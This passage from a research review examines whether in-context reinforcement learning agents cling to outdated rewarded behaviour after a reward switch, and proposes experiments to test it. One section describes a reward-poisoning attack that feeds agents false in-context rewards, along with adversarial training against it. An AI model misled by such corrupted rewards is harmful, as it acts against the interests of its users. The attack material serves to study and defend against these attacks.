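Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from $P(\tau \mid D)$ and taking the best action for it. This is posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling when applied to bandits. The agent explores without being told to, because it draws different tasks at different times while it is unsure which one it faces. In tasks with several steps, it has to keep the same sampled task for a whole episode. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a modified training procedure in which the model also reads the states and optimal actions so far in the episode, and they regard the version they tested as a practical approximation. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

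D and a* always come from the same τ, so $P(\tau \mid D)$ is the fixed-task posterior from the formal analysis. If the training tasks were the two bandits of that example, a perfectly trained model would need about fifty bad pulls to undo fifty good ones. Sampling its actions wouldn't speed this up much, because twenty pulls after the swap, arm A still has a lead of 24 rewards, and the model would try B about once in $10^{23}$ pulls. The theorem doesn't apply in Dark Room, because a context in which the same corner first gives a reward and then doesn't has zero probability in training.

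Collecting the training contexts differently wouldn't remove the model's assumption that the task is fixed. Lee and colleagues prove that two collection methods lead to the same trained model if both choose actions using only the data collected so far and can produce the same contexts. Random play and a sophisticated learning algorithm therefore both leave the model with this assumption.

One of their experiments does break the one-task condition. They trained a model on expert demonstrations of two tasks in a version of Dark Room, then tested it on a third task with only demonstrations of the other two in its context. The model combined parts of both into a path to the third goal, so it doesn't have to follow a demonstration to the end. However, they show only one path, and the context contained only expert behaviour, with no recent failures to contradict it.

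### The argument from single-regime windows

A model might learn either of two rules in Dark Room. Under the "stay" rule, the agent heads for the square where the context shows reward. The "leave" rule is the same, except that the agent starts to search if a square that used to give reward no longer does. When the goal is fixed, a square that has given reward once always gives it again, so the two rules choose the same action in every training window and have the same loss. They can differ only after a reward switch, and in the windows where they do, the stay rule's loss would be 4.6 rather than 0.04. If no training window contains a switch, the loss doesn't favor the leave rule, and more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

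This is the main theoretical reason to expect stale imitation, but it is easy to overstate. When rewards are noisy, a model can be penalised for trusting past success even if the reward rule never changes. A bad arm sometimes gives a reward on the first pull, and a model that stuck with it through a series of failures would predict the wrong action. Training on noisy tasks should therefore teach a model that enough failures outweigh earlier successes. It gives the model no reason to discount successes just for being old, so the result is the slow learner described in the formal analysis, which eventually recovers.

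The argument also doesn't show that a trained network will follow the stay rule. Because the two rules have equal loss, which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how easy each rule is to learn. The stay rule is simpler, which probably favours it, but only a test with an actual switch can show which rule the network follows.

Alternatively, learning histories might teach a general response to falling reward. Run and Ding note that these histories can include exploration and failure as well as improvement. A learner's returns sometimes dip, and a model that has learned how learners react might treat a reward switch as an unusually bad dip. But in a single-task history the goal doesn't change, so the learner's actions after a dip tend to lead back to the old goal, and the model is trained to imitate these actions. Run and Ding therefore expect a model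 to learn a pattern of adaptation if the histories themselves include changes in task or reward, which controlled experiments can test.

### When old actions count as evidence

The actions in the context can count as evidence, as well as the rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on contexts that contained varying shares of expert data. In such contexts, an arm that appears often is likely to be the best one, whatever rewards it returned. This model behaved more conservatively, much like an algorithm that avoids arms with little data. Their theory excludes these contexts because the expert's choices depend on knowledge that doesn't appear in the record.

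The two-armed bandit shows how much this could matter after a switch. Suppose that in the training contexts an expert pulls the better arm 90% of the time. A pull of A is then nine times as likely if A is the better arm than if B is. If the pull pays, the odds in favour of A rise by another factor of 9, to a total factor of 81. If it fails, they fall by a factor of 9, which cancels the evidence from the pull. After the switch, an agent that keeps pulling A never moves to B, because each failure leaves the odds where they were and each occasional payment raises them.

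| How often the expert pulls the better arm | Evidence for A from fifty old pulls | Average change per pull of A after the swap | Pulls needed to return to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (actions carry no information) | 88 nats | −1.76 nats | 50 |
| 80% | 157 nats | −0.37 nats | about 420 |
| 90% | 198 nats | +0.44 nats | never |

Above a threshold of about 85%, a model that predicts the training data as well as possible will keep imitating stale choices permanently. The model makes this mistake in deployment, where it treats its own pulls as if a better-informed expert had chosen them.

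Something similar probably affects Algorithm Distillation. Its slices leave out the earlier part of the learner's history, and in Dark Room the source algorithm had 100 actors whose histories Laskin and colleagues saved separately. An actor's route therefore reflects experience that the slice doesn't contain. Training on these slices may teach the model to treat the route as a clue to the goal even when the route earns nothing. The strength of this effect in a trained agent has to be measured by experiment.

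### What has Algorithm Distillation learned?

Laskin and colleagues argue that to predict a learner's actions, a model has to infer the learner's current policy and how that policy is about to improve. On this account, the trained model runs a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. It learned new tasks in fewer episodes than the source algorithm needed. This was true even for a single-actor source algorithm when they trained the model on every tenth episode of that algorithm's history.

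Sceptics have a much simpler explanation, that the agent may just return to wherever the last episode was rewarded and wander about if there was no reward. This rule could do well in Dark Room, where the tasks differ only in which of the 81 squares gives a reward, so one rewarded step in the context is enough to identify the task. The larger environments only partly answer this objection. Dark Key-to-Door has 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training, but the same rule solves it if the agent applies it first to the key and then to the door. Watermaze, a 3D maze that the agent sees as pixels, requires it to recognise places from patterns on the walls, but the goal still stays in one place and always gives a reward.

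The results of Lee and colleagues count against the simplest version of the sceptical account, in which the agent just returns to rewarded squares. When the context contained random interactions, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer walked directly to the goal. An agent that returned to rewarded squares should have done the same, but Algorithm Distillation did worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to Algorithm Distillation's training target, which is somewhat better behaviour than the context shows and not necessarily the best. This suggests a third account, in which the model estimates how competent the recent behaviour was and acts a little more competently. Sceptics can accept much of this, since a model that copies learners could also learn to be clumsy when its context looks clumsy.

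*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits the third account. In Dark Room, an agent's return sometimes dropped sharply by chance, and Algorithm Distillation then often did worse for several episodes and recovered slowly. The goal hadn't moved, so relying on the older successes in its context would have helped. This is almost the opposite of stale imitation, and Algorithm Distillation may therefore give up an outdated goal fairly readily but then have trouble finding the new one.

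They also trained agents on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with obstacles such as locked doors and lava, and tested them on four other types. They report that in-context learning carried over to the new types, which a rule about one rewarded square can't easily explain.

The accounts make different predictions for the opening case, where the goal moves from the left corner to the right and the context holds the last four runs.

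| What the model has learned | While a rewarded walk to the left is in the context | Once only unrewarded runs remain | After the first reward on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general learning algorithm | Walks left less and less, at about the rate at which that algorithm unlearns | Searches away from the left corner | Improves as it gains experience |
| Return to a rewarded square | Keeps walking left | Wanders | Walks straight to the right corner |
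| Act slightly better than the recent runs | Becomes less reliable with each failure | Moves like a beginner | Improves gradually |

If the return rule uses only the latest episode, one failure is enough to start the agent wandering. A more informative test would keep one old rewarded walk in the context permanently. An agent that returns to any rewarded square would keep walking left until it found another reward, while a general learner should eventually discount the old walk. Even a general learner could be slow to do this, because a learning algorithm that has converged on one goal often explores very little, and a faithful copy would too.

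### What a demonstration in the prompt conveys

Prompt-DT is a version of Decision Transformer that reads part of a demonstration before its usual context. *DT-JEPA* describes the demonstration as encoding information about the task, so that the model can adapt to a new task from a few examples. A demonstrated walk to the left corner shows where the goal is, which moves lead there, how the moves work and what return to expect.

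The alternative is to give the model the task's parameters, which here are just the goal's coordinates. These should work as well as a demonstration if the model uses the demonstration only to find the goal, but not if it copies the moves. Comparing the two prompts on the same tasks is therefore a good test of what a model takes from a demonstration. When the goal moves, an operator can correct the two coordinates, whereas the old walk still leads to the left corner even if someone corrects its return labels. Coordinates that nobody updates are no better than an old demonstration.

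Whether a model learns to use demonstrations depends on its training data. If the observations reveal the task, or if there are few enough tasks to memorise, the model can reduce its loss without using the prompt. Laskin and colleagues avoided this by choosing environments in which observations don't easily reveal the task. Run and Ding cite evidence that models shift between memorising and learning from context depending on how "bursty" the training data is, meaning how much related examples cluster together. A window with several runs at the same goal is bursty, which gives the model reason to use earlier runs but also to copy them. Burstiness may therefore strengthen stale imitation as well as attention to context, unless some windows show earlier runs that no longer apply.

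### Adding values to imitation

Several newer methods try to do better than copying recorded actions by estimating how good those actions were. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, introduced the Decision Importance Transformer, which has no optimal actions to learn from. It imitates poor data but gives more weight to the better actions in it:

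$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIT}} = -\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\left(\frac{\hat A(s_h^i, a_h^i)}{\eta}\right)\log T_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i, D^i)$$

The sum runs over the H steps of m trajectories. The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much more return an action brings than the recorded policy would average from the same state. All the experiments used η = 1, which gives an action with an advantage of +1 a weight of 2.7 and an action with an advantage of −1 a weight of 0.37, so the better action counts about seven times as much. In the Dark Room data, the average reward was less than 30% of the optimum. Imitation without the weights did poorly on new goals, while the weighted version started below Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and soon overtook both. Across all the experiments, the weighted version matched the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in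 most settings. It also beat Prompt-DT in every test on two sets of robot-control tasks.

These advantage estimates still assume one reward. Dong and colleagues compute them with two further transformers, which read earlier states and returns from the same trajectory, and each trajectory comes from a single task. If the reward changed halfway through a trajectory, later estimates would rest partly on returns from before the change. The value estimates are also used only in training, so the deployed agent has just its policy and context. The weighted loss compares good and bad actions within one regime and doesn't train the model to recognize when a regime has ended.

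Q-learning goes further and replaces the recorded action as the target. It learns the value of each action by moving its estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', C_{t+1}),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the in-context version, the estimate also depends on the context. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* gives its main conclusion in its title, although the histories it describes again come from algorithms that each train in one environment. On such histories, the reward and the next value in the formula always belong to the same regime, so the values learned from them assume that the current reward will last. The formula itself doesn't require this. With switches in the training data, the value of walking left could fall as soon as the context showed that the left corner had stopped paying.

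Zhang and colleagues keep imitation but add a value estimate to the context. At each step, their model predicts an action and a "context value", the expected discounted return given the current state and everything in the context. It then adds this prediction to the context, where later steps can use it. The training loss is the usual imitation loss plus the squared error of the value prediction. The target value is the measured return of the policy that produced the data, so it mostly indicates how competent the learner was at that point.

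This made adaptation steadier on most tasks. The tests used 20 unseen tasks for each of six Minigrid types and measured how often an episode's return fell by at least 5% from the previous episode's. These drops were less frequent than with Algorithm Distillation on five of the six types, for instance 0.2% against 4.9% on a task that involves unlocking a door. They were more frequent on one of the lava tasks, at 5.2% against 3.7%. Average returns were higher on all six types, though sometimes only slightly. On four of the types, the method also had a higher average return than an in-context form of conservative Q-learning, a Q-learning variant designed for recorded data.

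The definition of context value again refers to one fixed task. After a reward switch, the context would contain the model's old, optimistic predictions as well as the old rewards, until newer steps pushed both out. This could matter because the policy relies on the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues froze them or set them to zero during deployment, average returns fell on both task types they tried. A prediction that failed to respond to a switch would resemble a frozen one, but a prediction that fell quickly could be a useful sign that the old behaviour no longer works. Their experiments kept the reward fixed within each task, so they don't show which would happen.

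### Filtering out the failures

Another option is to keep the imitation loss and change the histories. Run and Ding group filtered learning histories with training curricula and added noise as methods that make improvement within the context easier to learn. These changes can greatly improve or worsen performance. In the Minigrid tests, a noise-based variant of Algorithm Distillation had an average return of 0.15 on a crossing task, compared with 0.93 for the original, although it came close to the original on the two lava tasks.

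Filtering doesn't need an explicit value estimate, but any filter that scores a history by its returns relies on those returns measuring the same thing throughout. Suppose a filter keeps only histories in which returns rise steadily. On a fixed task, this removes learners that got stuck or became worse. In the opening case, the best realistic sequence of returns is a series of 13s, then a 5 in the run where the agent discovers the switch and guesses the new corner correctly, then 13s again. The filter would discard this history because of the fall to 5, even though it shows the response to a reward switch that the model needs to learn.

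## Controlled experiments: trajectory-trained agents after a reward switch

The training loss doesn't determine whether an agent copies its old successes after a reward switch, so finding out requires an experiment. When the goal moves, the return falls partly because the agent has to search for the new goal, so a valid test has to show how much of the fall comes from the old runs in the context.

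### Four contexts for the same decision

Run and Ding describe a protocol for this. The evaluator records high-return trajectories under the old reward, changes the reward, and keeps the weights fixed. The agent then faces the same situation several times, each time with a different context. In the opening case, it stands at the centre of the room with the reward now in the bottom right corner, and the four contexts could be:

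- no context at all
- valid context, for example one recent run that reached the right corner
- the same valid run plus the ten old walks to the left corner
- the agent's own history, cut at the switch so that only later runs remain

The cut history can be the same as the valid context, but it often contains weaker evidence. If the agent has only walked left since the switch, its cut history contains only failures, whereas an evaluator can supply a successful run as valid context.

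Stale-context sensitivity is the performance the agent loses when the evaluator adds stale evidence to an otherwise identical valid context:

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid}) - J(\text{valid} + \text{stale})$$

Here J is the expected return. Recovery time is the number of steps or episodes after the switch until performance returns to a stated fraction of the best possible. The post-switch area under the curve adds up the expected returns of the first K episodes, starting with the switch at episode τ:

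$$\text{AUC}_{\tau:K} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} J_{\tau+k}$$

The returns below are invented. They show what the test might find for one agent over five runs, where the best possible return in each run is 13.

| Context at the start (invented returns) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 41 |
| One new run to the right corner | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 64 |
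| The same run plus ten old runs | 0 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 36 |
| Own history, cut at the switch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 45 |

The old runs lowered this agent's return by 12 units in the first run and by 28 over all five. Even with one good run alongside ten old ones, the agent does worse than with an empty context. If recovery means earning 90% of the best return, the agent recovers in run 4 both with the old runs and with an empty context, so recovery time would not show this loss.

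A slow learner would produce a different table. For example, it might earn 2, 5, 9, 12 and 13 after reading the new run, whether or not the old runs were in its context. Its stale-context sensitivity would be zero, and its problem would be poor use of any evidence.

The first run gives the cleanest comparison because the two contexts differ only in the old runs when it starts. After that, an agent that walks left also collects less useful experience than one that walks right, so the five-run total includes both the direct effect of the old runs and its later consequences.

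### When sensitivity to old evidence is reasonable

An agent can have a positive stale-context sensitivity without making a mistake. One example is the agent that allows a 1% chance of a swap before every pull in the two-armed bandit from the formal analysis. The arms have just swapped, and the valid context is one failed pull of A. Given only that failure, the agent puts a 90% probability on B being the better arm, pulls it and earns 0.9 on average. If fifty successful pulls of A from before the swap precede the failure, it gives B a probability of only 10%, pulls A and earns 0.1 on average. Its stale-context sensitivity is therefore 0.8, even though it weighs all the evidence correctly. After three failures in a row, it would pull B in either case, and the sensitivity would be zero.

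An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with increasing amounts of new evidence and, where possible, compare the agent with an ideal one given the same contexts. This comparison is easier in Dark Room, because one rewarded visit to the right corner is enough to identify the goal's current location. After that visit, an ideal agent that knows the goal can move would have a sensitivity of zero. A real agent's sensitivity could even be negative, since it can still learn from the old runs how to move around the room.

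### Designing the comparison

Run and Ding recommend testing agents with stale evidence that was strong under the old reward, such as a demonstration with a high return. Agents ignore mediocre old runs too easily, so a test that uses them will underestimate the problem.

The experiment also needs to control for context length, because ten old runs add 200 steps, which could lower performance regardless of their content. Run and Ding suggest a comparison context of the same length, with neutral padding or valid current runs in place of the old ones. Neutral padding is hard to find in Dark Room because any walk reveals that some squares are empty. Walks that only revisit squares already known to be empty from the valid run would probably work.

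The evaluator can also vary the number of old runs while holding the new evidence fixed. If recovery takes longer with more old runs, the old context is outweighing the new evidence, an effect Run and Ding call context inertia. Of the three bandit agents in the formal analysis, only the one that assumes no change would recover more slowly with more old runs.

Finally, some trials should leave the reward unchanged. Otherwise, an evaluator could mistake the instability that Zhang and colleagues found in Algorithm Distillation for a reaction to the switch.

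Low sensitivity also needs checking, because an agent that follows only its last few rewards would have it. Bringing back the old reward would expose such an agent. Run and Ding also compare the agent's ordinary performance with its performance when someone cuts the history at the switch. If the agent does well only with the cut, the model can act on the right evidence but can't identify it.

Run and Ding propose this protocol but report no results from it. The experiments below were run for other purposes, and each covers only part of the protocol.

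### A language model on changing maps

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, ran the experiment closest to the opening case. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to play Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They used DQN, a form of Q-learning, rather than imitation, so the model learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring given the episodes in its context. Its weights stayed fixed during the tests.

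In one test, the map changed without announcement after 30 episodes. Averaged over 50 trials, the model's return dropped and then nearly recovered. This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can adapt to a new task after a long stretch on another.

It is weaker evidence about reward switches because the holes, the starting square and the size of the map changed along with the goal. The old episodes were therefore misleading about which squares were safe and where the edges were, as well as about the reward. A model that fell into a new hole on the old route might have been chasing the old goal, or heading for the new one with outdated information about the holes. The extra changes also make the switch easier to notice. If the agent can see its position, a different starting square shows before the first step that something has changed, whereas in the opening case the first sign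 comes only on the eighth step.

The timing of the switch matters even more. In training, the map also changed every 20 to 40 episodes, and the test changed it after 30, the middle of that range. If the training intervals were spread evenly, an ideal agent that had seen 30 episodes on one map would assign a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, to a change at that point. That is nine times the rate assumed by the alert bandit agent, and the ideal agent would need very little contrary evidence to infer that the map had changed. The model may therefore have recovered because it had learned roughly how long maps last. Testing changes after 5 or 100 episodes would show how much this contributed.

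Rentschler and Roberts also didn't test deleting the old episodes at the switch, so we can't tell why the recovery was incomplete. The old episodes might have held the model back, or it might have needed more time on the new map. Deleting the old episodes in half of the trials would distinguish between these explanations and require no further training.

The result is consistent with the earlier point about training with Q-learning on data that includes switches. It doesn't show whether Algorithm Distillation or the Decision-Pretrained Transformer would recover, since both learn by imitation from tasks that never change.

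### Tasks that change only between tests

Several other papers appear to address this question. Xu, Li and Ren (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer to infer a probability distribution over the best policy from its experience. The agent samples actions from this distribution, so it explores widely while it is uncertain and less as evidence accumulates. It clearly outperformed standard methods on test tasks outside the range of the training tasks, with both sparse and dense rewards.

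"Shift" here means the difference between training and test tasks. As in the bandit test by Laskin and colleagues, the outdated assumption is in the agent's weights, so a good result doesn't show how the agent treats old successes in its context.

*Heuristic Transformer* (Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa, 2026) also changes the reward between tasks. It trains one network to summarise past experience as a belief about the reward, and a transformer to predict optimal actions from that belief and the experience itself. In Dark Room, this agent adapted faster than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and earned more in the early episodes. It also kept its lead when some of its moves randomly went in the wrong direction.

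The design would be useful in a switch experiment because it keeps old evidence in two separate places, the belief and the runs in the context. After moving the goal, an evaluator could reset the belief and keep the old runs, or remove the old runs and keep the belief. If the agent recovered only after the belief was reset, the belief would be the source of the problem. Without such a test, there is no particular reason to expect either to respond well to the switch, since both networks learned from tasks with one fixed reward each.

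Run and Ding also cite *Towards Unpredictable Worlds*, a 2025 conference submission by Wang, Cui and colleagues on continual in-context reinforcement learning in changing environments. They cite it for several of their measures, including recovery time and the area under the curve after a switch. They give no numbers from it in that discussion, so we can tell from the citation that others are working on recovery within a lifetime, but not how well their agents recover.

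### When the rewards in the context are false

There is better-controlled evidence on the related question of what happens when the rewards an agent reads are misleading. In *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer against an attacker that changes the rewards the agent sees during deployment.

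Their basic task is a bandit with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average reward lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker picks a number φ(i) for each arm i, and the agent sees

$$\tilde r_h = \begin{cases} \bar r_h + \varphi(i) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ \bar r_h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the true reward from pull h. In the main experiments ε is 0.4, so about 200 of the 500 rewards are false. The attacker learns by trial and error which shifts reduce the agent's true reward the most, and it pays a penalty if the shifts are too large in total (if the square root of the sum of their squares exceeds 3).

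Suppose the two best arms have averages of 0.8 and 0.6. Within its budget, the attacker can lower the better one by 2.1 and raise the other by 2.1 on the 40% of pulls it corrupts. The observed averages are then 0.8 − 0.4 × 2.1 ≈ 0 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.1 ≈ 1.4. An agent that compares averages will settle on the wrong arm, and more pulls will make it more confident. The true values can still be recovered because 60% of the rewards from each arm are genuine and the false ones are seven standard deviations away from them.

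Sasnauskas and colleagues measured regret against always pulling the best arm. The best of five such arms gives an average reward of 5/6 per pull, so always pulling it would give a total reward of about 417 over 500 pulls.

| | True rewards | Attacker trained against the original model | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 27.2 |
| After adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.8 | 45.4 |
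| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 19.1 |

The attack raised the original model's losses from about 3% of the available reward to 14%. The standard algorithms did worse. Thompson sampling lost 23%, and a version of UCB designed to withstand corrupted rewards had a regret of 85.0.

For adversarial training, the researchers trained the model and its attackers at the same time on 200 tasks. The model received the corrupted rewards, but its training target was still the arm that was truly best. Under the same attacker, this removed about 72% of the damage, but the model did slightly worse when all the rewards were true. That decline makes extra practice on bandits an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

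Another experiment used a version of Dark Room with 25 squares and two goals, worth 1 and 2 per step. The original model earned an average of 302 in 200 steps with true rewards, but 140 under an attacker trained against it. The adversarially trained model earned 269 under that attacker and 241 under one trained specifically against it. With true rewards, it earned 266, 12% less than the original model.

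These results show that the original model's choices depend heavily on the rewards in its context. A model that ignored those rewards couldn't respond to a reward switch.

### A false reward calls for the opposite response

Under this attack, the true reward never changes and only true rewards count toward the score, so an agent should often keep pulling a good arm that suddenly seems to fail. After a reward switch, it should stop pulling that arm, so training a model to distrust surprising rewards could make stale imitation worse.

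Suppose an agent has pulled one arm 60 times at an average reward of 0.8, and then the arm's average permanently falls by 2.1. After 40 more pulls, 60% of the recorded rewards are near 0.8 and 40% are near −1.3. The attacker in the earlier example produces the same mixture. A model that ignored order and had learned to trust the larger group of rewards would stay with the arm until the new rewards outnumbered the old ones. The order distinguishes the two cases, because an attacker's false rewards are scattered through the record while the rewards after a switch all come at the end.

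The poisoning experiments can't test this prediction because each test began with an empty context and the corruption was present from the first pull. The agent never had a long record of genuine success that later became outdated. An evaluator could test the prediction by giving both models a context with an old regime followed by a new one. If the adversarially trained model took longer to leave the old arm, that would be a strong reason not to use robustness to false rewards as a substitute for the ability to adapt.

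It isn't clear that the model learned to trust the larger group, though. The random shifts in the table offset each arm's reward by an amount chosen once at the start, with no aim of misleading the agent. The direction of a shift should make no difference to a model that discards outliers, but the adversarially trained model had a regret of 45.4 under these shifts, against 27.2 for the original. It seems to have learned the pattern of purposeful attacks on bandits. In the small Dark Room, however, adversarial training raised the average return under random shifts from 124 to 220, so this explanation may not hold in every task.

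One attacker could change its behaviour during the test in response to the agent's past pulls. Against this attacker, a model trained only against fixed shifts had a regret of 88 ± 20, compared with 98 ± 19 for the original model, so the training gave little or no protection. Training against the adaptive attacker lowered the regret to 37 but raised the regret on true rewards from about 12 to 21.

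### Training with switches and training without

The obvious remedy for stale imitation is to include reward switches in the training data. The earlier argument about the stay and leave rules suggests that a small number could be enough. Suppose the stay rule heads for a goal that has moved in only one prediction in a hundred. With the losses from that example, its average loss is

$$0.99 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 4.6 \approx 0.086,$$

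more than twice the loss of the leave rule. Training should be able to detect a difference of that size, although the calculation doesn't tell us how quickly.

The training target affects how easily switches can be added to the training data. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, one could join interactions from an old task to interactions from a new one and use the best action in the new task as the target. The model would then have to infer which part of the context still applies. Including some contexts with only the old task, and that task's best action as the target, would prevent the model from succeeding by always ignoring the earliest steps.

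Joining two histories would work less well for Algorithm Distillation. The second history begins with an untrained agent's random moves, so the behaviour in the joined record changes before any reward goes missing. The model could learn to return to random moves at unpredictable times, without learning to react to a missing reward. To avoid this, the source algorithm would have to keep running through the switch with its weights intact. The model would then learn to imitate that algorithm's recovery, which could be very slow if the algorithm had stopped exploring. A source algorithm that restarts after a change, like the expert in the bandit work by Chen and colleagues, would be better to imitate.

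Run and Ding suggest several kinds of training window. One is a contrastive pair, in which two contexts share the same observations but differ in their rewards. For example, both contexts could show the same walk to the left corner, with a reward on the eighth step in only one of them, so that a model could predict both targets only by reading the reward. Other windows label the moment of the change, leave it unlabelled, bring back an old regime, or include demonstrations that no longer apply. Run and Ding expect models trained on expert histories from a stable task to trust old demonstrations too much after a change. They also warn that a model trained on data of mixed quality could confuse poor behaviour with a changed environment. They base these expectations on reasoning and don't test them.

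In the Frozen Lake test and Chen and colleagues' cosine-wave bandits, rewards changed while old evidence remained in the agents' context. Both experiments used models trained on similar changes. Neither included a matched model trained only on fixed tasks, so we can't say how much training on changes contributed to the results.

The poisoning study does include a before-and-after comparison, with mixed results. Exposure helped a great deal against attackers of the same form, including ones trained against other algorithms, but did almost nothing against the adaptive attacker. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, a workshop paper with a similar approach, reports better robustness to disturbances in deployment after pretraining on adversarial variations of the training environments. If training on reward switches works the same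 way, a model that learned to handle a goal that moves abruptly every 30 episodes may still fail when the reward fades gradually or first moves after 500 episodes.

A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same number of windows from the same tasks, with switches in only one copy's data. The test should place switches at intervals that neither copy has seen, to show whether the copy trained with switches had learned to recognise outdated evidence or had only memorised when switches occur. The comparison would also show how much performance that copy loses on tasks that don't change, which the bandit calculations suggest is small but not zero.

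### Which experiments isolate stale imitation

To show stale imitation, an experiment needs old successes in the context, a changed reward, and a comparison in which only the old successes are missing.

| Experiment | What made the evidence misleading | Did training include similar changes? | Old successes in context? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts, Frozen Lake | New goal, start, holes and map size | Yes | Yes | Return before and after the change |
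| Chen and colleagues, bandits | All rewards followed a cosine wave | Yes, at other frequencies | Yes | Standard bandit algorithms |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues, bandits and Dark Room | False rewards, with the true reward unchanged | Only for the adversarially trained model | No | The same model with true rewards |

None of these experiments isolates stale imitation. In the Frozen Lake experiment, the temporary loss before the agent adapts could come from old evidence, the need to explore, or the harder parts of a new map. The cosine experiment shows that a transformer can keep up with rewards that reverse on a regular schedule. Sasnauskas and colleagues isolate the effect of misleading rewards by running the same model with and without them, but those rewards were false from the start.

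## Reward-relabelling tests in language models

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer was trained to learn from rewards, and its choices changed a great deal when Sasnauskas and colleagues fed it false ones. A general-purpose language model has mostly learned to continue text, so it may use a prompt full of scored attempts mainly as examples to continue. If the model makes little use of the scores, it is unlikely to detect a reward switch, because at first only the scores change. Reward relabelling tests whether a model uses the scores by changing them on recorded attempts while leaving the attempts themselves the same.

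### Changing the scores but not the attempts

The most detailed test of this kind is by Kwon and colleagues at KAIST. A model attempts the same task many times, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in its prompt. Two of the three benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are sets of Python programming problems, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that the program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text-based simulation of school science experiments, in which the agent acts step by step and earns rewards for progress.

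The researchers compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards at all, and flipped rewards, which they computed as

$$r_{\text{flipped}} = r_{\max} - R(\tau) + r_{\min}.$$

Rewards for a programming problem run from 0 to 1. A program that passed 90% of its tests gets a label of 0.1, and one that passed 10% gets 0.9. A baseline model attempted each task with no memory of earlier attempts.

In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B worked through 40 tasks per benchmark, with 50 rounds for each programming problem and 10 for each ScienceWorld task. It clearly beat the baseline with true rewards, and still did much better than the baseline on all three benchmarks when the rewards were flipped. Its curve with flipped rewards was closer to the true-reward curve than to the baseline, though it did slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming problems. The model improved about as much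 with random rewards, or with none, as with true ones.

The curves may be less similar than they look. On HumanEval+, the final score was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). On ScienceWorld, true rewards did 0.76 points worse than random ones (interval −9.4 to 7.9). These intervals rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Kwon and colleagues report no such test for true against flipped rewards, where an effect should be largest.

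The past attempts also differed between conditions in this experiment, because the model produced new ones as it went along. To fix this, a second experiment gave every condition the same five attempts, which the model had produced without any memory. It covered 30 problems from each programming benchmark and six models, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. Three of the models were open (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B) and three were commercial (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite).

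| Outcome with true rewards | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over having no memory | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and better than both flipped and random rewards | 14 | 3.9% |

Kwon and colleagues call the last group reward-sensitive and conclude that the content of the rewards has little direct influence.

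### Why 14 out of 360 overstates the case

In 213 of the 360 pairs, the stored attempts didn't help, so there was no gain that the rewards could have caused. These included 50 of the 60 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and the same number for Qwen-3-4B. In some of the 213, the model may already have solved the problem every time. The other 147 pairs are the informative ones, and 14 of them (9.5%) were reward-sensitive.

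Even 9.5% is hard to interpret. If rewards had no effect and no conditions ever tied, true rewards would still come first among the three in about a third of pairs (49) by chance. Also requiring true rewards to beat the baseline should raise this number. The observed count is far lower, probably because ties were common and the classification puts every tie in the group where rewards made no difference. That group includes any problem that the model always solves once it sees five attempts, whatever their labels.

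The measurements for each problem were also noisy. Each score averages 15 generated programs, five for each of three sets of attempts. If about half of the programs pass, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the experiment is too small to show whether rewards matter on a particular problem. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same classification to the first experiment, half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive. Small effects of the rewards may add up over 50 rounds, or the result may be chance.

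### How much more likely an attempt becomes once the model has seen it

The strongest evidence in the study comes from measuring how often the model repeats programs from its prompt. Kwon and colleagues took ten stored attempts at a programming problem and sampled 500 new programs from Qwen-3.5-9B in each condition. They counted a new program as a repeat if it had the same structure as a stored one, ignoring differences such as spacing. When the prompt contained no attempts, 16.3% of the new programs still matched a stored one, because the same model had written the stored attempts. Adding the attempts to the prompt without rewards raised this to 34.3%.

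They also measured the effect of a single attempt $\tau^*$ on the model's probabilities:

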